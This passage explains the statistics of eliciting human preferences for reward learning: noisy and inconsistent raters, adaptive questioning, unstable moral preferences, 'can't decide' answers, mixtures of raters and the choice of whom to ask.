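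Testing confident predictions requires questions away from the median. Suppose the asker is 95% sure that the rater prefers A, and the assumed error probability p is 0.2. The rater should then pick B with probability 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 23%. If the rater picks B in 35 of 100 such questions, the model is very probably wrong. Each of these questions provides 0.056 bits, compared with 0.278 for a question at the median, so replacing ten median questions with checks loses about as much information as eight median questions provide. The asker should also look at which pairs produce the contradictions. A higher error probability would spread them evenly, while noise that grows near ties would concentrate them in pairs with thresholds close to w.

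Repeated questions can reveal persistent errors, but only when combined with a check of the rater's answers against the fitted reward function. Suppose a rater consistently misjudges 10% of pairs and also slips at random on 12.5% of answers, so that 20% of answers are wrong overall. Repeats would agree 68% of the time if all those errors were independent, but here they agree 78% of the time. An asker who looked only at repeats would conclude that the error rate p is 0.125. Answers to many different pairs, however, would contradict the fitted reward function about 20% of the time, and the gap between 12.5% and 20% shows that some errors persist. It takes about a hundred repeats to distinguish 78% agreement from 68% with reasonable confidence.

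*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* proposes a partial safeguard for an asker who doesn't trust any noise model. The asker divides the questions into three equal parts, uses one part for halving questions and another for random questions, and fits an estimate to each. The remaining questions are ones on which the two estimates disagree, and the asker keeps whichever estimate the answers contradict less often. With n questions in total, the expected error rate of the chosen estimate exceeds that of the better one by at most √(3/n), or 10 percentage points for 300 questions and 5 for 1,200. But because the asker judges both estimates by the rater's own answers, this method can't detect a mistake that the rater makes on every pair of a certain kind.

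## What if the rater has no single stable reward function?

The remedies so far assume that the rater has a fixed w and sometimes reports it wrongly. But a person may change priorities halfway through the questions, or may have had no settled priorities to begin with.

Some of the best data on this come from moral choices, because researchers have put the same cases to the same people many times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had four or five features, such as years of life gained and number of dependents. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order.

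On easy pairs, participants gave the answer they themselves chose most often at least 99% of the time. On pairs that divided people, Boerstler and colleagues report that participants departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time, although the figures for the four individual pairs range only from 10% to 14%. In the larger of their two studies, 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent. By a rough calculation, two answers from one person to the same divisive pair would agree about 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the ChatGPT users who judged pairs twice.

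Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. Participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 or 10). They also changed their minds more often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. The logistic choice model predicts this second pattern even if w never changes.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes in the weights themselves by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people and 89% for models of a simulated participant who always followed one rule. The researchers take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated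 participant never made a mistake, so random errors by the real participants could explain at least part of the gap.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers to the repeated pairs varied 6–20% of the time. Models from two sessions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, which constant random errors wouldn't cause. The correlation was weak, though, at −0.12.

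Averages also hide large differences between people. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of two measures, how consistent their answers were and how consistent their fitted models were. The 147 who were above the median on both relied increasingly on their most important feature. The 153 who were below it on both kept using many features and changed how much each one counted. Models trained on participants' own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this second group than for the first. In three of four tests, errors for the second group also became more common as more questions passed since training.

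A rater may gradually base their choices on fewer features because they are tired and cutting corners, or because they have worked out what matters to them. The earlier weights are the better guide in the first case, and the later weights in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish the two cases, and suggest also collecting people's reasons.

### Is there a preference to find?

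*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some answers express no preference at all. It draws on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that many people who gave an opinion on a political issue gave an almost unrelated one when asked again months later. People can be similarly inconsistent when they rate language models. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

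That example comes from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases where someone gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real preference, usually because the content gave no reason to have one. In another 14, the person had constructed a preference on the spot. One person, for instance, rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

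A rater with no preference is a channel with an error probability of one half, so no method of questioning can extract information from it. A constructed preference still carries some information about what the person considers important. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference. But they object to treating every inconsistency this way, because some inconsistencies depend on the wording or order of the questions.

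Unstable preferences are a particular problem for adaptive methods if the questions help form those preferences, because the encoder then changes the message while sending it. An adaptive method chooses each question based on the rater's earlier answers, so a single mistaken answer could lead two people who began with the same views to get different questions and end up with different views.

People may hold stable values but apply them inconsistently to particular cases. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that calls this the "value-action gap". On this view w exists, and the inconsistency is noise in the channel. The kidney data give this view some support, since people probably could not be 99% consistent on easy pairs without some settled priorities. But an asker who halves the posterior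 soon runs out of easy pairs, and on hard ones it is difficult to distinguish a rater who applies stable values inconsistently from one who has no stable values.

### Tests with unsteady raters

Keswani and colleagues used simulations to test active question selection when its assumptions fail. Each simulated rater weighed between 3 and 15 features, with weights between −1 and 1, and answered between 5 and 50 comparisons. The researchers compared two active methods with random questions. One method chose the pair closest to the current boundary between "A" and "B", and the other used BALD, which picks the pair with the largest information gain. For all three, they fitted the same kind of linear model to the answers and used it to predict 1,000 new choices. They averaged each result over 50 simulated raters.

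| What goes wrong | Information gain against random questions | Boundary rule against random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights change, 5 features | Usually ahead again within 10 to 20 questions | Recovers more slowly |
| Weights change after 20 or 30 answers, 10 features | Often level or behind | Often level or behind |
| Rater uses a decision tree | Slightly ahead with many features, level or behind with few | Level or behind with few features |
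| Some features interact | Ahead if interactions are few | Ahead if interactions are few |
| Features are missing from the model | Lead shrinks as more are missing | Lead shrinks as more are missing |
| Noise on the answers | Ahead, even with strong noise | Ahead with weak noise, level with strong |
| Noise in the weights | Level in most cases | Level in most cases |

The simulated raters changed their weights in one of four ways: they kept only the most important feature, kept only a random feature, went from one feature to all of them, or switched to an entirely new set of weights. Both active methods were always ahead of random questions before the change, and they recovered worst from the complete switch. After that switch, with ten features, neither did better than random questions for the rest of the 50 comparisons.

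### Why old answers mislead an adaptive asker more

Any method can have out-of-date answers in its record, but an adaptive method also uses them to choose new questions. The eight possible raters from earlier have weights on brevity, politeness and originality that are each 0.5 or 1.5, with p = 0.2. If the rater has answered three brevity questions, each time indicating a low weight, the odds that the brevity weight is low are 64 to 1. A first question about politeness would then be far more informative than a fourth about brevity.

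If the rater now starts to care about brevity, the asker will be slow to notice, because it asks only about politeness and originality until it is about equally sure of all three features. An asker that chose among the three at random would return to brevity a third of the time. Either way, it takes about five more brevity questions, on average, to bring the odds back to even. An adaptive asker can ignore a changed weight for much longer with ten features than with five, which fits the simulations.

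When only one weight is unknown, the asker can't neglect it, but new answers still have to outweigh the old ones. Suppose w is 0.3 for the first 20 answers of Horstein's scheme and then jumps to 0.7. By then, the density at 0.7 has typically fallen to about 1% of its starting value. It then recovers by 0.278 bits per answer, so the asker needs about 23 more answers to make 0.7 as plausible as it was before the first question. If w had stayed at 0.3 for 100 answers, the asker would need more than 110.

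Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving less weight to old ones. The second option limits how much the asker can know. If each answer loses 5% of its weight with every new one, all the answers together never count for more than 20 full-weight answers. At p = 0.2, 20 answers provide less than 6 bits, but locating w to 1 part in 128 takes 7.

Another option is to allow for changes in w when applying Bayes' rule. Before each question, the asker could replace 1% of the posterior with an even spread over all values, as if there were a 1% chance that the rater had just adopted a new w. The density at every value would then be at least 1% of its starting level. If the rater did change, the asker would need on average at most about 24 answers to raise the density at the new value back to its starting level, no matter how many answers came before the change.

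The asker can also make some questions random, so that no feature goes untested for long. If one question in five is random and provides almost no information, a search that needed 32 answers needs 40. Random questions only keep features from being neglected, so they work best combined with some forgetting. Keswani and colleagues point out that most such fixes require knowing in advance how the rater is likely to change.

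### Noise on the answers and noise in the weights

The simulations used two kinds of noise, and active selection helped against only one of them. With noise on the answers, the rater calculates the difference in reward correctly and then adds a random amount to it. With noise in the weights, the rater draws slightly different weights for each question and applies them without error.

An asker can overcome noise in the answers by choosing options that differ more. This doesn't work when the noise is in the weights, because larger differences also enlarge the noise. Suppose a rater's w varies from question to question in a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.32, this rater contradicts the average preference 42% of the time, however much the two options differ.

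Information gain probably stayed ahead under strong noise on the answers, but not under noise in the weights, because it tends to pick pairs with large feature differences. These pairs are more informative than others only when the noise is on the answers. When the noise in each weight was about as large as the weight itself, all three methods learned poorly.

The two kinds of noise can look the same on any single pair. To tell them apart, an asker could ask about several pairs that have the same threshold but trade-offs of different sizes, and check whether people answer more consistently as the trade-offs get larger.

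### When the model leaves something out

A linear reward function can't describe a rater who follows rules such as "never choose an answer with a factual error, and otherwise choose the shorter one". With enough answers, the asker's estimate converges on the best linear approximation, which may still predict badly. In the simulations, active selection lost most of its advantage with such raters because it was choosing questions to distinguish between models that were all wrong.

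Missing features cause a similar problem. Suppose a rater also cares about politeness, but the asker records only accuracy and brevity. If politeness varies independently of the other two, it behaves like extra noise. But if short answers tend to be curt, the rater's dislike of curtness looks like a dislike of brevity, and the estimate of w will be too high no matter how many questions the asker poses.

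Keswani and colleagues propose richer models that allow features to interact, with a penalty that removes interactions the data don't support. With ten features, including all 45 pairwise interactions raises the number of weights from 10 to 55. By the earlier estimate of 3.6 answers per weight at p = 0.2, halving the typical error would then take about 200 answers instead of 36, unless the penalty removes most of the interactions early on.

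### What a forced choice hides

All of these raters had to pick one option. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people with several priorities they may be unable to weigh against each other. In the version they simulate, each feature the person cares about counts as evidence for one option or the other. The person is indifferent if there is little evidence in total, and in conflict if there is plenty but it is nearly balanced.

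Suppose a rater has w = 0.5. In one pair, A is better by 0.5 in accuracy and worse by 0.5 in brevity, and in another pair both differences are 0.05. The threshold is 0.5 for both pairs, and if forced to choose, the rater picks A half the time in each. But the rater is torn over the first pair and doesn't care about the second. Larger differences make a logistic rater more decisive, whereas here they add evidence for both responses in proportion, so the rater becomes more conflicted.

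People do seem to experience this. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of 20 interviews in which participants each talked through three kidney decisions. One participant said of a decision, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this".

A simulation tested how forcing undecided raters to choose affects learning. It used raters whose preferences depended on five features. When undecided, some raters tossed a coin, some went by their most important feature that favored either option, and some chose the patient most like themselves. The program treated all of their answers as ordinary logistic choices. The error in the learned weights was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error.

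Decisions based on those weights still lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake on average, because the weights pointed in roughly the right direction. In the worst case they lost 17% to 39%, and raters who favored people like themselves caused the largest losses.

The obvious alternative is to let people answer "I can't decide". The asker can then discard those answers or learn from them, and Flanigan and Si found a large difference between the two approaches. The table gives the error in the weights after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2, at a moderate level of indecision.

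| Treatment of undecided raters | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Forced to choose, with errors exactly as the logistic model predicts | 0.16 |
| "Can't decide" answers discarded | 0.34 |
| "Can't decide" answers used | 0.014 |

An undecided answer is useful because it shows that the two sides are close. Suppose belief about w is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the rater makes no errors. Suppose also that, for the pair with differences of 0.5, the rater is in conflict whenever the balance of evidence is less than a quarter of the total. An answer of "I can't decide" then places w between 0.375 and 0.625. With this third option, the question yields 1.56 bits on average, more than any two-way choice could.

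Discarding the answer loses this information and also distorts what remains. A rater with w = 0.5 can't decide on any such pair whose threshold is near 0.5, so the asker would discard every answer near the point where the search should end.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let participants answer "about the same", which they did in 148 of 821 judgments. The paper excludes these answers, along with the unreliable "slightly better" judgments, and uses 291 clear preferences. This is reasonable for testing whether a model predicts clear preferences, but it removes much of the evidence about where people's preferences switch from one option to the other.

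The simulated gains depend on raters reporting indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might choose "can't decide" too often to avoid the effort of deciding. At the highest level of indecision they tried, idealized forced choices did better than allowing that answer. Asking raters to distinguish conflict from indifference barely changed the results, so a single "can't decide" button may be enough.

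No button would help a rater express priorities that concern a whole set of decisions. Suppose someone wants one group of patients to receive kidneys slightly more often than another. This person might choose the favored group every time they are asked about a single case. A program that treats each case separately would then give that group every kidney, which is close to the worst possible policy by the person's own standards. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal some priorities of this kind. They propose first asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to find out how much each one matters.

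### Many raters are not one noisy rater

Reward models usually learn from the pooled answers of many raters. Suppose 60% of raters have w = 0.8 and 40% have w = 0.2, every rater answers wrongly 20% of the time, and each question goes to a random rater. For any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, the answer will be "higher" 56% of the time.

An asker who runs Horstein's scheme on these answers, assuming a single rater with p = 0.2, will probably find neither group. The search gets stuck, as it can when the assumed error probability is too low. In 25 typical answers, 14 are "higher", so belief in 0.8 falls to 3% of its former level and belief in 0.2 falls even further. The median settles between the groups, at a point that depends largely on the first few answers, and the asker becomes confident of a value that nobody holds.

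With random thresholds, the posterior would eventually settle near 0.8, because a small majority answers "higher" at every threshold between the groups. The same would happen in Horstein's scheme if the asker assumed an error probability of 0.44. Either way, the reward function represents the majority, and the asker treats the other 40% of people's differing answers as mistakes.

The asker can detect the mixture by checking whether people agree with themselves more often than with each other. In this example, one person gives the same answer twice 68% of the time, while two people agree 51% of the time. If everyone shared a single noisy w, the two figures would be equal. Detecting a mixture is a better reason to repeat questions than estimating p alone, but it requires the asker to record who gave each answer.

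Keeping a separate posterior for each person solves the problem, but at about 32 answers per person, estimating a single weight for each of a thousand raters would take about 32,000 questions. The asker can use fewer questions by learning from everyone what the groups are and then finding out which group each person belongs to. If the asker already knows that everyone has a w of 0.2 or 0.8, about five questions are enough to place a new person with roughly 98% confidence. Liu and colleagues describe personalized reward models that share information in a similar way, using a limited number of common patterns to link facts about the rater to the features of an answer.

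### Whose answers should count

Another approach is to give more weight to reliable people. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how robots should behave in social situations, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for each participant. It then weights participants by how consistently they answer, to reduce noise while keeping real differences of opinion.

However, weighting raters by consistency can change the overall judgment as well as reduce noise. In a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be an effect of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room for inconsistency. But a developer who filters raters this way may unintentionally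 build a stricter model.

Two raters can also each be perfectly consistent while answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and the other may take it to mean comforting.

If raters do share a reward function and differ only in reliability, the asker can choose whom to ask. A rater with a constant error probability of 0.1 is worth up to 1.9 times the fee of one with a constant error probability of 0.2, the ratio of their capacities.

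*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a logistic rater who makes more mistakes can be more informative than a more reliable one, because the frequency of the mistakes reveals how close the options are. Suppose the asker knows that A is better but not whether the difference in reward is 0.2 or 0.6. A rater with β = 50 would pick A almost every time in either case, so the answer would provide almost no information. A rater with β = 5 would pick A 73% of the time if the difference is 0.2 and 95% if it is 0.6, so the answer would provide 0.07 bits.

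Barnett and colleagues tested a program that chose among 21 simulated raters, with β ranging from 0 to 4, to learn how three features affect preferences for restaurants. It asked reliable raters first to learn which features count for or against a restaurant, then less reliable ones to learn how much. Over 100 random comparisons, it learned more accurately than a program that always asked the most reliable rater. This advantage matters only if the asker needs to know how much each feature counts. The method also requires knowing each rater's β, since otherwise inconsistent answers could come from either a careless rater or a close comparison.

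*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) removes that requirement by estimating β for each rater, and it also accounts for differences in what raters charge. Liu and colleagues describe other methods that let a rater's reliability vary by topic and that choose the comparison and the rater together.

Rater selection of this kind becomes risky when people want different things. Barnett and colleagues assume that all raters share one reward function and leave differences in taste to future work. With the two groups above, their program could treat a 56% to 44% split as evidence that the options are nearly equal, when most raters have a clear preference but disagree with each other. Choosing whom to ask would then also determine whose w the program learns. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the target as something developers must choose before any estimation. It can be the average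 person's reward function, a particular group's, each individual's, or a compromise that works reasonably well for everyone.
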